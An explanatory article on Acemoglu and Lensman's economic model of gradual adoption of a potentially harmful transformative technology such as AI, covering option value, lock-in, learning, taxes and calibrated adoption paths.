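# How Fast to Adopt a Transformative Technology When Its Disaster Risk Is Unknown

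## The adoption problem and the concepts it rests on

Economists call a technology transformative if it can spread to every part of an economy and raise the rate at which output grows. Examples include the internal combustion engine and the transistor. Some transformative technologies may also do serious harm, and nobody can tell beforehand whether they will. Once schools, offices and factories have reorganised around such a technology, they may find it hard to go back. The adoption problem is how fast to let the technology spread while its risk is unknown. Adopting it everywhere at once brings the growth early but exposes the whole economy to any harm, while holding back gives up output every year and may prove unnecessary if the technology is safe.

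Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the problem in this form in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), written during a public argument about artificial intelligence. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments for at least six months. In May a group of researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Acemoglu and Lensman observed that economists had done little work on such proposals, and that it was unclear whether slowing down a promising technology ever makes sense. The closest earlier models, by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, weighed growth against the risk of extinction, but they did not include learning or cover how quickly different sectors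 should adopt a technology. A revised version of the paper appeared under the same title in the journal *AER: Insights* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024).

In this work, "disaster" means the event that reveals the technology to be harmful and starts the damage in every sector using it. Extinction is the extreme case. The harms Acemoglu and Lensman list are disinformation that weakens democracy, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production.

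### Time, chance and belief

Gains and harms come at different times, so a planner usually adds them up by discounting, which gives a unit of output less weight the later it comes. At 4 per cent a year, the rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical illustration, 100 units twenty years from now count as much as about 45 units today.

Nobody knows when a disaster would come either, so economists model its timing with an arrival rate, λ, which is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if the technology is harmful. A rate of 0.05 means roughly a 5 per cent chance each year and an average wait of twenty years. The chance stays the same however long the wait has already lasted, and actual waits vary widely. At this rate, about 39 per cent of harmful technologies would cause a disaster within ten years, while 37 per cent would still not have caused one after twenty.

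The belief, written μ, is the current probability that the technology is harmful at all, meaning that a disaster will ever come, given that none has come yet. Acemoglu and Lensman start it at 0.2. They took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10 per cent, and doubled it to include lesser harms. With μ at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, the chance of a disaster in the first year is about 1 per cent.

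Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, which here is the absence of a disaster. Suppose 1,000 technologies look alike and 200 of them are harmful. After ten years, about 121 of the harmful ones and all 800 harmless ones have still caused no disaster. Of these 921 technologies with clean records, 121 are harmful, so ten years without a disaster are only mildly reassuring, lowering the probability that a technology is harmful from 20 per cent to 13 per cent.

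### Option value: why a favourable bet may be worth postponing

The case for waiting predates the debate about AI. It comes from environmental economics, where the typical question was whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can lower its net benefits, and that efficient policy will then generally restrict the project to some degree. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He found that planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the expected value of an outcome.

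A hypothetical example shows why. A technology yields 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.2 it is harmful, and in that case it causes damage of 70 in the second period unless society can withdraw it. Everyone learns the truth after the first period. The example ignores discounting because it has only two periods.

| Choice | If harmless (chance 0.8) | If harmful (chance 0.2) | Expected value |
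| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt now, withdrawal impossible | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 − 70 = −50 | 6 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Adopt now, withdrawal works half the time | 20 | 10 or −50, so −20 on average | 12 |

The first two rows show that a positive expected value is not enough to justify adopting now, because society can also adopt later. Adopting now is worth 6, waiting is worth 8, and never adopting is worth 0. An ordinary cost-benefit study would compare only adopting now with never adopting, and so would favour going ahead. Waiting gives up the 10 that the technology would have produced in the first period, but it avoids a 0.2 chance of a second period with 10 of output and 70 of damage. Avoiding that net loss of 60 is worth 12 in expectation, which is more than the 10 given up, so society should wait.

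In the third row, adopting at once becomes the better choice, although the technology is just as dangerous. If withdrawal works half the time, waiting avoids an expected loss of only 6 but gives up 10. The two choices are equally good when the chance of lock-in is five in six. Making withdrawal easier is also valuable. Raising the chance that it works from zero to one half raises the value of the best available plan from 8 to 12, so society should be willing to give up as much as 4 for that improvement.

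Lock-in is usually a matter of degree, so the model expresses it as a probability, η, that a sector using the technology cannot switch back after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of large language models in secondary schools, which may prove impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, makes a similar point about forests. After farmers clear a primary forest, a secondary forest that looks much the same may still grow, though its ecology will differ.

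For waiting to be worthwhile, society must also learn something in the meantime. Suppose that no news arrives after the first period. A society that waited would know no more in the second period than in the first. Adopting would then have an expected value of 10 − 14 = −4, so society would decline. Waiting would be worth nothing, and adopting now, at 6, would be the right choice. The OECD chapter treats uncertainty, irreversibility and learning as conditions that must all hold before delay can be worthwhile.

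Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general argument. A decision-maker who will know the truth can pick the better action in each case, and so gets the average of the best outcomes. This is never smaller than the best of the average outcomes, which is all a decision-maker can get if they must pick one action for all cases without knowing the truth (an instance of Jensen's inequality). In the example, the two figures are 8 and 0 for a society that has not adopted in the first period. Fisher also showed that the same formula describes a firm deciding whether to build a factory this year or next. The firm's right to invest resembles a financial option because the firm can use it later or let it lapse.

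Economists call the gain option value or quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher originally chose the second name to distinguish it from an older concept tied to risk aversion. Economists measure it in two ways, which give different numbers. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define it as the value of information to someone who has kept the choice open, which is 8 in the example. The OECD chapter recommends using the difference in value between waiting and the best plan that commits society today, which is 8 − 6 = 2. This second figure is more useful for deciding whether to wait.

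The size of option value in real decisions is much less certain than its existence. Fisher and Hanemann worked through a partly hypothetical case of a wild relative of corn, found in a remote Mexican mountain range, that breeders might turn into a perennial crop. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for developing the land and $0.763 billion for preserving it. Option value still came to $0.328 billion, so immediate development made sense only if its current benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that sum. By contrast, the OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. According to the chapter, there are too few studies to say whether this is typical.

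The 1974 results are also limited in theory. They are secure when the choice is all or nothing, or when benefits rise in proportion to the amount of development. Outside those conditions, later economists found cases in which the prospect of learning leads a decision-maker to commit more at the start. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reviewed this work in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* and argued that the genuine exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. Acemoglu and Lensman's model falls within the secure conditions, since each sector either uses the new technology or does not, and society is risk-neutral.

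A more serious worry is that delay can also have irreversible effects. According to the OECD chapter, climate policy has this difficulty because a government cannot recover money it has spent on cutting emissions, but if it waits, it cannot undo the resulting warming. Quartz, a business news site, reported a related objection to the 2023 paper from the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggested that rival nations might develop less safe or more threatening AI. In the two-period example, waiting is better by only 2, so an expected permanent loss of more than 2 from delay would remove the case for waiting.

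The example also treats the whole economy as one block. Suppose instead that sectors differ in the damage they would suffer, and that none can withdraw. A sector facing damage of 30 gets 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 14 from adopting now and 8 from waiting, so it should adopt now. The same is true of any sector facing damage below 60. If the belief in a disaster were 0.1 rather than 0.2, this cut-off would rise to 110. So the best plan for an economy is often to adopt in some sectors and wait in others. Acemoglu and Lensman work out the same comparison in continuous time, which gives each sector its own starting date.

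### Private incentives and the Pigouvian tax

So far we have treated society as a single decision-maker. In practice firms decide, and a firm may not bear all the harm it causes. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who made the decision. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the social media platform that carries it.

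In the two-period example, with withdrawal impossible, suppose the firm bears 20 of the 70 in damage and the public bears the other 50. Adopting now is worth 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 16 to the firm, and waiting is worth 8, so the firm adopts at once, although society as a whole would do better to wait. The firm holds the same belief about the danger as everyone else and need not be reckless to make this choice, because it counts only its own share of the damage.

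A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges the decision-maker for the harm that falls on others. The expected harm to others here is 0.2 × 50 = 10. If the government charges the firm 10 for using the technology in the first period, adopting now is worth 6 to the firm, the same as it is worth to society, and the firm waits. Acemoglu and Lensman would call this charge a use tax, because it applies to use before any disaster. They reserve "Pigouvian" for a tax due after one. To set the charge, the government needs to know the probability of harm and how much of the damage the firm will escape, but it does not have to dictate when the firm should adopt.

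### The parts of the problem

Each part of the adoption problem builds on the ones before it. The gain comes from a new technology whose quality, in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, grows faster than that of the old one. They assume that the potential harm grows with the technology's capabilities, so a better technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Lock-in determines how much of that damage continues after society discovers the harm. Learning determines how soon society discovers it, and whether it can do so by watching or only by using the technology. Private incentives make the best adoption date for a firm differ from the best date for everyone. Policy is the attempt to bring the two dates together through a tax, a temporary restriction or a ban.

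## How the best adoption date for each sector is derived

In the two-period example, adopting at once gained society 10 and exposed it to a 0.2 chance of losing 60. Acemoglu and Lensman make the same comparison continuously for every sector of an economy, as a disaster comes to seem less likely and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. This gives the date when each sector should switch from the old technology to the new one, which it should then use for as long as no disaster occurs.

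### The economy and its two technologies

The economy has a very large number of small sectors, whose outputs add up to one final good. A sector using the old technology produces QO, the quality of that technology. A sector using the new technology produces αQN, where QN is the new technology's quality and α measures how well it suits the sector. QO and QN grow at steady rates gO and gN, and gN is larger than gO.

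The quality gap, q, is the logarithm of QN divided by QO. It is zero when the two technologies are equally good, and a gap of 0.18 means the new one is about 20 per cent better. The gap widens each year by gN − gO. If the new technology's quality grows 0.6 percentage points faster, it takes thirty years to build a 20 per cent lead from an equal start.

The new technology does no harm before a disaster. After one, each sector still using it causes social damage of δQN a year, measured in the same units as output. If α is 1 and δ is 3, a sector does 3 units of damage for every unit it produces, for a net loss of 2. Damage is proportional to QN. For example, an AI system that writes better language also writes more damaging disinformation. Sectors differ in δ, but the main analysis assumes that δ is at least as large as α in every sector, so society would want them all to return to the old technology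 after a disaster.

When disaster strikes, each sector using the new technology has an independent probability η of being locked in, meaning that it cannot go back to the old technology and continues to produce and cause damage forever. Before the disaster, a sector can switch between the two technologies at any time and at no cost. A sector therefore risks lock-in only if it is using the new technology when the disaster strikes.

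The disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, class this as a model of learning by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the assumption for simplicity, though they also argue that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used. Oddly, the assumption means that a disaster can strike while no sector is using the technology. Such a disaster does no damage, and society learns from it to stay with the old technology. The model has a single disaster for the whole economy, but the results are the same if each sector has its own disaster and beliefs about each one follow the same path.

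The planner is risk-neutral and maximises expected output minus damage, discounted at a yearly rate ρ. For this sum to be finite, ρ must exceed the growth rate gN. If output grew at 5 per cent and the planner discounted at 4 per cent, each year would add more to the sum than the year before, so the total would be infinite and the planner could not use it to compare plans.

### What lock-in costs

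The derivation works backwards from the world after a disaster, where no uncertainty remains. Let W be the value of all future net output from that point. The return an owner requires from a financial asset equals the income it pays plus the rise in its price. The same rule applies to W, where the required return is ρW, the income is this year's output minus damage, and the price rise is the rate at which W grows. This relation is a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation.

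For a single sector whose net output is now Q and grows at rate g, W also grows at rate g. The equation then becomes ρW = Q + gW, so W = Q/(ρ − g). At a discount rate of 4 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, a stream of output is worth 1/(0.04 − 0.02) = 50 times its current yearly amount.

A sector that returns to the old technology is therefore worth QO/(ρ − gO). A locked-in sector is worth (α − δ)QN/(ρ − gN), which is zero at best, because damage is at least as large as output. The cost of lock-in is the difference between the two:

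QO/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α)QN/(ρ − gN)

The first term is the output that the old technology would have produced. The second is the net harm from having to keep the new one. Suppose that both technologies have quality 100, α is 1, the discount rate is 4 per cent, and the growth rates are 2 per cent for the old technology and 2.6 per cent for the new. The loss from lock-in is then 5,000 in a sector where δ is 1, because damage cancels the new technology's output. Where δ is 3, the loss is about 19,300, or 193 years of output at the current level.

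### The adoption condition

Let V be the value of the whole economy before any disaster. Its equation has one more term, for the risk of a disaster. The required return, ρV, equals this year's output, plus the yearly chance of a disaster times the change in value it would cause, plus the rate at which V changes while no disaster occurs. The yearly chance of a disaster is μλ, where μ is the probability that the technology is harmful and λ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is.

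The planner can choose a technology for each sector at each moment separately, because a sector's choice today affects only its current output and its expected value if a disaster comes now. The choice does not affect later quality, and it does not affect later beliefs because information arrives at the same pace whatever anyone adopts. If no disaster comes, the sector can choose again a moment later.

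A sector that keeps the old technology produces QO. If disaster strikes, it is still free to use the old technology and is worth QO/(ρ − gO). A sector that uses the new technology produces αQN. If disaster strikes, it has a chance 1 − η of the same free value and a chance η of the locked-in value. Subtracting one case from the other gives the condition for using the new technology:

αQN − QO > μλη × [QO/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α)QN/(ρ − gN)]

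The left side is the flow gain, the extra output from using the new technology now. The right side is the yearly chance that disaster strikes and locks the sector in, multiplied by the loss from lock-in. The comparison in the two-period example had the same form.

Suppose that thirty years have passed without a disaster, with the growth rates just used, equal starting quality, a prior belief of 20 per cent, λ at 0.05 and η at 0.5. The belief has fallen to 5.3 per cent, so the chance of disaster and lock-in together is about 1 in 760 a year. If the old technology's quality is now 100, the new one's is about 119.7, and using it gains 19.7 a year.

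The risk of lock-in in any one year is tiny, but the loss would be large enough to determine whether a sector should adopt yet. In a sector with δ at 2, lock-in would cause a loss of about 13,550, and the expected loss is 17.9 a year. That is less than the gain, so the sector should be using the new technology. With δ at 3, the loss would be about 22,100 and the expected loss 29.2 a year, which is more than the gain, so the sector should still wait.

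The condition includes the current belief but no forecast of later beliefs, so at a given belief the planner would make the same choice today whether or not more news was coming. Learning matters because the planner can reconsider a sector held back today when the belief is lower, having lost only the output of the years in between. Acemoglu and Lensman write in their introduction that gradual adoption is best "because this enables greater learning", which fits the benchmark model only loosely. In that model, holding back keeps the most dangerous sectors from being exposed while information comes in, but it doesn't produce any extra information.

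### Why each sector switches once

Dividing the condition by QN shows how it changes over time:

α − exp(−q) > μλη × [exp(−q)/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α)/(ρ − gN)]

Here exp(−q) is QO/QN, the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's. As the new technology improves relative to the old, this fraction falls towards zero, so the left side rises towards α. The right side falls towards zero because exp(−q) falls and μ declines with every year that passes without a disaster. If the left side starts below the right, it overtakes it once and stays above it. If the condition already holds at the start, the sector switches immediately. Every sector therefore has exactly one switching date, which is finite however large δ is.

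For the sector with δ = 3, with the old technology's quality again set to 100 in each year, the gain from adopting rises from 12.7 in year 20 to 19.7 in year 30 and 27.1 in year 40. Over the same years, the expected loss falls from 44.4 to 29.2 and then 18.9. The two are equal shortly after year 35, so the sector should switch then.

Both the falling belief and the widening quality gap contribute to this. Without a lead in quality, the new technology would offer no gain to a sector with α at 1, and that sector would never adopt it. If the lead grew but society learned nothing and the belief stayed at 20 per cent, some sectors would still adopt because the gain would eventually outweigh the risk, but the most dangerous sectors would not. With damages spread evenly from 1 to 5, adoption would level off at 70 per cent of sectors if the new technology grew at 2.6 per cent, and at only 10 per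 cent if it grew at 3.8 per cent.

A higher δ raises the expected loss and leaves the gain unchanged, so sectors with more potential for damage switch later. Adoption is gradual in this model only because sectors switch on different dates. The model has no adjustment costs or shortages of engineers or equipment, and each sector switches completely on a single date. If all sectors had the same δ, α and η, the whole economy should switch on the same day.

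The order of adoption need not depend on damage alone, because ease of withdrawal can also matter a great deal. In the *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) analyze a more general version in which sectors differ in α and η as well, and find that each still has its own switching date. In year 30 of the case above, a sector with a lock-in probability of 0.5 should be using the new technology if its δ is below about 2.2. That limit rises to 3.9 if the lock-in probability is 0.25 and falls to 1.3 if lock-in is certain. It may therefore be best for a dangerous sector that can withdraw easily to adopt before a milder one that cannot.

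### The damage threshold

When α and η are the same everywhere, one number describes the best policy for the whole economy at any moment. This is the damage threshold, L, the value of δ at which a sector is exactly indifferent between the two technologies. To find it, replace δ by L in the condition, turn the inequality into an equality and solve:

L = α + (ρ − gN) × [(α − exp(−q))/(μλη) − exp(−q)/(ρ − gO)]

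Every sector with δ below L should be using the new technology. L rises with α and with the quality gap, because both make the new technology more productive, and falls as the belief in a disaster rises. The first term in the square brackets is the flow gain divided by the chance of disaster and lock-in, so it is the largest loss the gain could justify. The second term subtracts the old technology's output, which a locked-in sector would lose even if its damage only cancelled its production.

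Adoption is the share of sectors whose damages are below the threshold L. If damages are spread evenly from 1 to 5, this share is (L − 1)/4 for L between 1 and 5. It is zero while L is below 1 and 100 per cent once L reaches 5.

### The published calibration

To see how slow the best path might be, Acemoglu and Lensman chose plausible parameter values. The old technology grows at 2 per cent, in line with trend growth in developed economies, and the discount rate is 4 per cent, which in this model is also the risk-free interest rate. Damages range from one to five times a sector's gross output, and α is 1. Half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back after a disaster. The two technologies start with equal quality. As above, the initial belief is 20 per cent and the arrival rate is 0.05.

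Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that the new technology would add either 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points to growth, which gives growth rates of 2.6 and 3.8 per cent. They based these figures on a 2023 forecast by Michael Chui and colleagues at the consultancy McKinsey, who expected AI and other automation to add between 0.6 and 3.6 points to growth in the United States up to 2040. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, the model cannot handle an advantage of 2 points or more, so it excludes the upper half of McKinsey's range.

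Putting these values into the formula for L gives the paths below. They describe an economy in which no disaster has happened yet.

| Year | Belief μ | Gap q (2.6% growth) | Threshold L (2.6%) | Adoption (2.6%) | Gap q (3.8% growth) | Threshold L (3.8%) | Adoption (3.8%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20.0% | 0 | 0.30 | 0% | 0 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0% | 0.18 | 1.02 | 0.4% |
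| 20 | 8.4% | 0.12 | 1.13 | 3% | 0.36 | 1.22 | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 0.18 | 2.16 | 29% | 0.54 | 1.57 | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 0.24 | 4.10 | 78% | 0.72 | 2.21 | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.30 | 7.70 | 100% | 0.90 | 3.32 | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 0.36 | 14.28 | 100% | 1.08 | 5.26 | 100% |

At 2.6 per cent growth, the first sector should adopt a little after year 18 and the last a little after year 43. At 3.8 per cent, the dates are just before year 9 and just before year 59. Acemoglu and Lensman report full adoption at about 40 and almost 60 years. The faster-growing technology should be adopted sooner in the first sector because it builds up a useful lead sooner, but later in the dangerous sectors because the damage it might do there also grows faster.

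No sector adopts in the opening years, partly because the old and new technologies are assumed to start at equal quality. A sector would gain nothing by switching in year 0, so even a very small risk rules it out. If the new technology were more than 25 per cent better on arrival, the threshold would start above 1 at either growth rate, and the least dangerous sectors should adopt at once.

Waiting removes much of the danger before any sector is exposed to it. At 2.6 per cent growth, about six in ten harmful technologies would cause their disaster before the first sector was due to adopt. By the time the last sector is due, society's estimate of the probability that the technology is harmful has fallen below 3 per cent at that growth rate, and to about 1.3 per cent at 3.8 per cent growth. The most dangerous sectors therefore wait until society is nearly sure that the technology is safe. At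 2.6 per cent growth, there is about an 18 per cent chance that the economy never reaches full adoption because a disaster happens first.

### Why adoption speeds up

In both cases adoption starts slowly and then accelerates, a pattern that economists call convex. It shows most clearly in the year in which each level of damage becomes acceptable:

| Social damage δ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
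| Switching year at 2.6% growth | 18 | 29 | 35 | 40 | 43 |
| Switching year at 3.8% growth | 9 | 37 | 48 | 54 | 59 |

At 2.6 per cent growth, the threshold takes about eleven years to rise from 1 to 2 but less than four to rise from 4 to 5. It speeds up even though learning slows down. The belief falls by almost 7 percentage points in the first decade and by only 2 in the fourth.

The planner cares about expected damage, which is the belief multiplied by the damage. When the belief halves, the net damage the planner will tolerate in a sector therefore roughly doubles. Once the belief is small, it halves roughly every fourteen years at this arrival rate, so learning alone would double the tolerable net damage about that often. Each doubling adds more than the last. A fall in the belief from 4 to 2 per cent thus opens more of the economy than a fall from 20 to 10 per cent, even though it is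 much smaller.

The quality gap can work against this. The gain from the new technology, as a share of QN, is α − exp(−q), which rises quickly when the technologies are close and flattens out as the lead grows. If the new technology pulled ahead very fast, most of this gain would come early, and the threshold could rise quickly at first and then slow down. Acemoglu and Lensman work out how fast would be too fast. Provided that the new technology is already the more productive one, the threshold accelerates if and only if gN − gO is smaller than a limit, G:

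G = λ × [1 + √(1 + K(α·exp(q) − 1))]/K, where K = [1 + μλη/(ρ − gO)]/(1 − μ)

This limit rises without bound as the belief falls and the quality gap widens, so it eventually exceeds any growth advantage and the threshold must then accelerate. In the calibration, K starts at about 1.56, which puts the limit, G, at 6.4 percentage points a year. The growth advantages in the two cases are 0.6 and 1.8 points, and the discount rate rules out advantages of 2 points or more. Any permitted advantage is therefore well below G, so adoption accelerates from the first sector to the last.

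Earlier versions of the article give the opposite condition. In the 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman wrote that the threshold accelerates when the growth advantage is larger than G, and that a large enough advantage would eventually produce acceleration. The proof in the paper's appendix has the inequality the other way round, and differentiating the formula for L twice confirms the proof. Under the condition as first stated, both curves in the calibration would slow down throughout, which contradicts the working paper's figure. The version dated November 2023 still has the mistake, although Acemoglu and Lensman had by then changed "convex" to "typically convex" in the abstract. The published article has the correct condition.

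Convex adoption also depends on how damages are distributed. Adoption has the same shape as the threshold described by G only because the model spreads damages evenly between their lowest and highest values. If most sectors instead had a δ close to 2, adoption at 2.6 per cent growth would surge around year 29, then slow as the few sectors with a higher δ followed. The switching date for any given δ would stay the same.

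The result changes when sectors differ in how productive the new technology is rather than in how much damage it could do. In their appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman give every sector the same δ and η and let α vary. A sector should then adopt once its α exceeds a productivity threshold, which falls over time. This threshold depends on how much extra output a sector needs to make up for a given expected damage. That amount is roughly proportional to μ, whereas the damage that a given gain can justify depends on 1/μ. Because μ falls by less each decade, the threshold also falls by less, and adoption slows as it proceeds, a pattern economists call concave.

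Acemoglu and Lensman prove this only for two technologies that grow at the same rate, once the belief is below a certain threshold. The threshold is about 31 per cent if both technologies grow at 2 per cent and the discount rate, arrival rate and lock-in probability are those of the main calibration. A society that starts with a belief of 20 per cent is therefore already below it. The general case is harder to handle, so the appendix presents the result as something that learning tends to produce.

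Calculations with unequal growth rates give mixed results. In the main calibration, with δ set at 3 in every sector, productivity varying across sectors and growth at 2.6 per cent, the α a sector needs falls from 1.71 at the start to 1.46 after ten years, 1.24 after twenty, 1.07 after thirty and 0.94 after forty. Each fall is smaller than the last, so if productivity is evenly spread, adoption slows throughout, as the appendix would suggest.

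At 3.8 per cent growth, the required α falls from 2.50 to 2.23, 1.91, 1.57 and 1.23 over the same dates, then to 0.94 after fifty years and 0.70 after sixty. The falls become larger for about three decades and then smaller, so adoption would follow an S-shaped curve. Adoption is gradual on both paths, but it does not keep speeding up to the end on either.

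## Why a faster-growing technology may call for slower adoption

In the published calibration, the technology that grows at 3.8 per cent a year starts to spread earlier than the one that grows at 2.6 per cent, but reaches its last sector later. If the potential damage is large, society should eventually be slower to adopt a technology that improves faster, which Acemoglu and Lensman call their most surprising result. One might expect the opposite, since society gives up more for each year it goes without a faster-improving technology.

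### Two opposing effects

Faster growth widens the quality gap sooner, which raises the term in square brackets in the formula for the damage threshold, L, and favours adoption. But it also shrinks the factor in front of the brackets, ρ − gN, which is the margin between the discount rate and the growth rate, and this favours waiting.

The margin matters because a locked-in sector's damage grows with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, total future damage is worth 71 times its current yearly amount if the technology grows at 2.6 per cent, and 500 times if it grows at 3.8 per cent. In year 40, the term in square brackets is 2.7 times as large for the faster technology, but the margin is a seventh as large. The net damage that society should tolerate in the next sector to adopt, L − α, is therefore 1.2 times the new technology's quality for the faster technology, compared with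 3.1 times for the slower one.

The reason to wait is that the damage will keep growing after lock-in. A higher level of quality does not by itself favour waiting, because it raises the gain and the damage in the same proportion.

Acemoglu and Lensman's second reason is that short delays matter less when a technology grows fast. One year of the new technology's output is 1/71 of its total discounted output at 2.6 per cent growth, but only 1/500 at 3.8 per cent. In the formula, the two reasons are the same effect. A smaller margin between the discount rate and the growth rate makes the permanent losses from lock-in larger relative to the year of gains lost by waiting.

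The effect is clearest when two technologies have the same lead over the old one and society holds the same belief about each. Suppose both are 20 per cent better than the old technology and society puts the chance of a disaster at 5.3 per cent. In the calibration, 29 per cent of sectors should use the technology that grows at 2.6 per cent, but only 4 per cent should use the one that grows at 3.8 per cent. The comparison over time is more complicated because the faster technology builds up that lead in ten years instead of thirty.

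As the technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, society's discounted welfare grows without bound, provided that no disaster arrives. Society gains enormously from such a technology even if it starts using it late, so the argument for slower adoption is not a reason to make the technology improve more slowly.

### The date after which waiting wins

To find out which effect is stronger, Acemoglu and Lensman differentiate the threshold with respect to gN. Slightly faster growth raises the threshold at date t as long as

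(1 + (ρ − gN)t) × (1 + μλη/(ρ − gO)) × exp(−q) > α

In the calibration, the left side starts at 1.25 and α is 1, so faster growth favours adoption at first. Over time, exp(−q) shrinks exponentially, while the first factor grows only in proportion to t and the second falls towards 1. The left side therefore tends to zero and eventually falls below α. From then on, slightly faster growth lowers the threshold. The economic reason is that a wider gap adds less and less to the gain from adopting, while faster growth still increases the loss from lock-in.

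The critical date comes earlier for faster technologies. In the calibration, it falls just before year 10 at 3.8 per cent growth, around year 35 at 3 per cent, and about year 251 at 2.6 per cent. At 2.6 per cent, every sector would have been using the new technology for two centuries by the critical date, so slightly faster growth would bring every sector's switching date forward. At 3.8 per cent, less than 1 per cent of the economy should have adopted by year 10, so slightly faster growth would delay almost every sector.

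The date of full adoption is therefore U-shaped in the growth rate. It falls from year 43 at 2.6 per cent growth to year 41 at 3 per cent, then rises to year 44 at 3.4 per cent and year 59 at 3.8 per cent. According to the published article's abstract, a higher growth rate leads to slower adoption if damages are large and proportional to the technology's productivity. The formal proposition guarantees lower adoption only after the critical date. Even between the two rates in the calibration, the faster-growing technology should be in use in more sectors until shortly before year 22.

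Acemoglu and Lensman also prove that adoption at any given date falls to zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. The margin ρ − gN shrinks to zero while the term in square brackets stays finite, so L falls to α and only sectors with damage below their output qualify for adoption. The effect is gradual: full adoption would come near year 70 with growth of 3.9 per cent, and near year 113 with growth of 3.99 per cent.

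### A different discount rate

The result is sensitive to the discount rate because it depends on the gap between that rate and the growth rate. The table shows the year of full adoption, calculated from the formula with all other values as in the published calibration. A dash marks cases that the model excludes because the growth rate is at least as high as the discount rate.

| Growth of the new technology | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 4% | Discount rate 6% |
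| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6% | 61 | 43 | 31 |
| 3.0% | – | 41 | 27 |
| 3.4% | – | 44 | 25 |
| 3.8% | – | 59 | 24 |
| 5.0% | – | – | 29 |
| 5.8% | – | – | 53 |

At a discount rate of 6 per cent, the technology that grows at 3.8 per cent should reach every sector seven years before the one that grows at 2.6 per cent. At this rate, permanent damage is worth 29 times its yearly amount for the slower technology and 45 times for the faster one. Lock-in is then about 1.5 times as bad with the faster technology, instead of 7 times, and that difference is too small to outweigh the faster technology's larger lead in quality.

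The U-shape remains at a discount rate of 6 per cent, but its lowest point moves from growth of about 3 per cent to about 3.9 per cent. In general, then, faster growth delays full adoption once the growth rate is close enough to the discount rate. Whether a real technology is in that range depends on its growth rate, which economists have to forecast, and the discount rate, which they have to choose. Acemoglu and Lensman's choice of 4 per cent is defensible, but which of their two curves reaches full adoption first depends on it.

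*AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*, an early critique from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, rejected the whole Ramsey growth framework, a modelling tradition in which a planner adds up a society's discounted welfare over time. Economists also use the framework to estimate the social cost of carbon, and the institute considers its scientific basis shaky. That objection would apply to most of the economics of long-term risk. The table gives a narrower reason for caution, since changing the discount rate by two percentage points is enough to reverse the comparison.

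### Damage that does not keep pace with output

The result also depends on damage growing as fast as the technology. In their appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman replace proportional damage with a fixed yearly amount in each sector, ranging from one to five times the sector's initial output. Damage then starts at the same level as in the main calibration but does not grow. Under this assumption, the threshold always rises with the growth rate, and adoption is much faster. Solving their condition numerically gives full adoption around year 21 at 2.6 per cent growth and around year 10 at 3.8 per cent, compared with years 43 and 59 in the main calibration.

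The difference arises because output eventually outgrows fixed damage. Even in the most dangerous sector, society would want to return to the new technology after a disaster once its extra output exceeded the damage, around year 94 at 2.6 per cent growth and around year 55 at 3.8 per cent. Lock-in is therefore harmful only during the years when the technology is a net burden, and faster growth shortens that period. Output would also overtake damage that grows slightly more slowly than output, though that could take centuries.

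Small damages have a similar effect. In a sector where δ is 0.5, harm after a disaster cancels half of what the new technology produces. Society should go back to the old technology if a disaster strikes early, but return to the new one when its quality is twice the old one's. If the two start at equal quality, that takes about 116 years when the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and 39 years when it grows at 3.8 per cent. Before any disaster, the sector should adopt the new technology after between eight and nine years in the slower case and after two in the faster case.

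Acemoglu and Lensman prove that adoption in sectors like this always rises with the growth rate. Some delay can still be best even when growth is almost as high as the discount rate. In the calibration, a sector whose damage is just below its output should then wait about eight years. Its future output is worth a nearly infinite amount whether or not the sector gets locked in, but the decision depends only on the difference between the two cases, which stays finite.

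The abstract of Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper linked slower adoption to damages proportional to the productivity gains, without saying that the damages must be large. A footnote said the result could reverse in sectors where damage is smaller than output. The published abstract includes the condition that damages be large.

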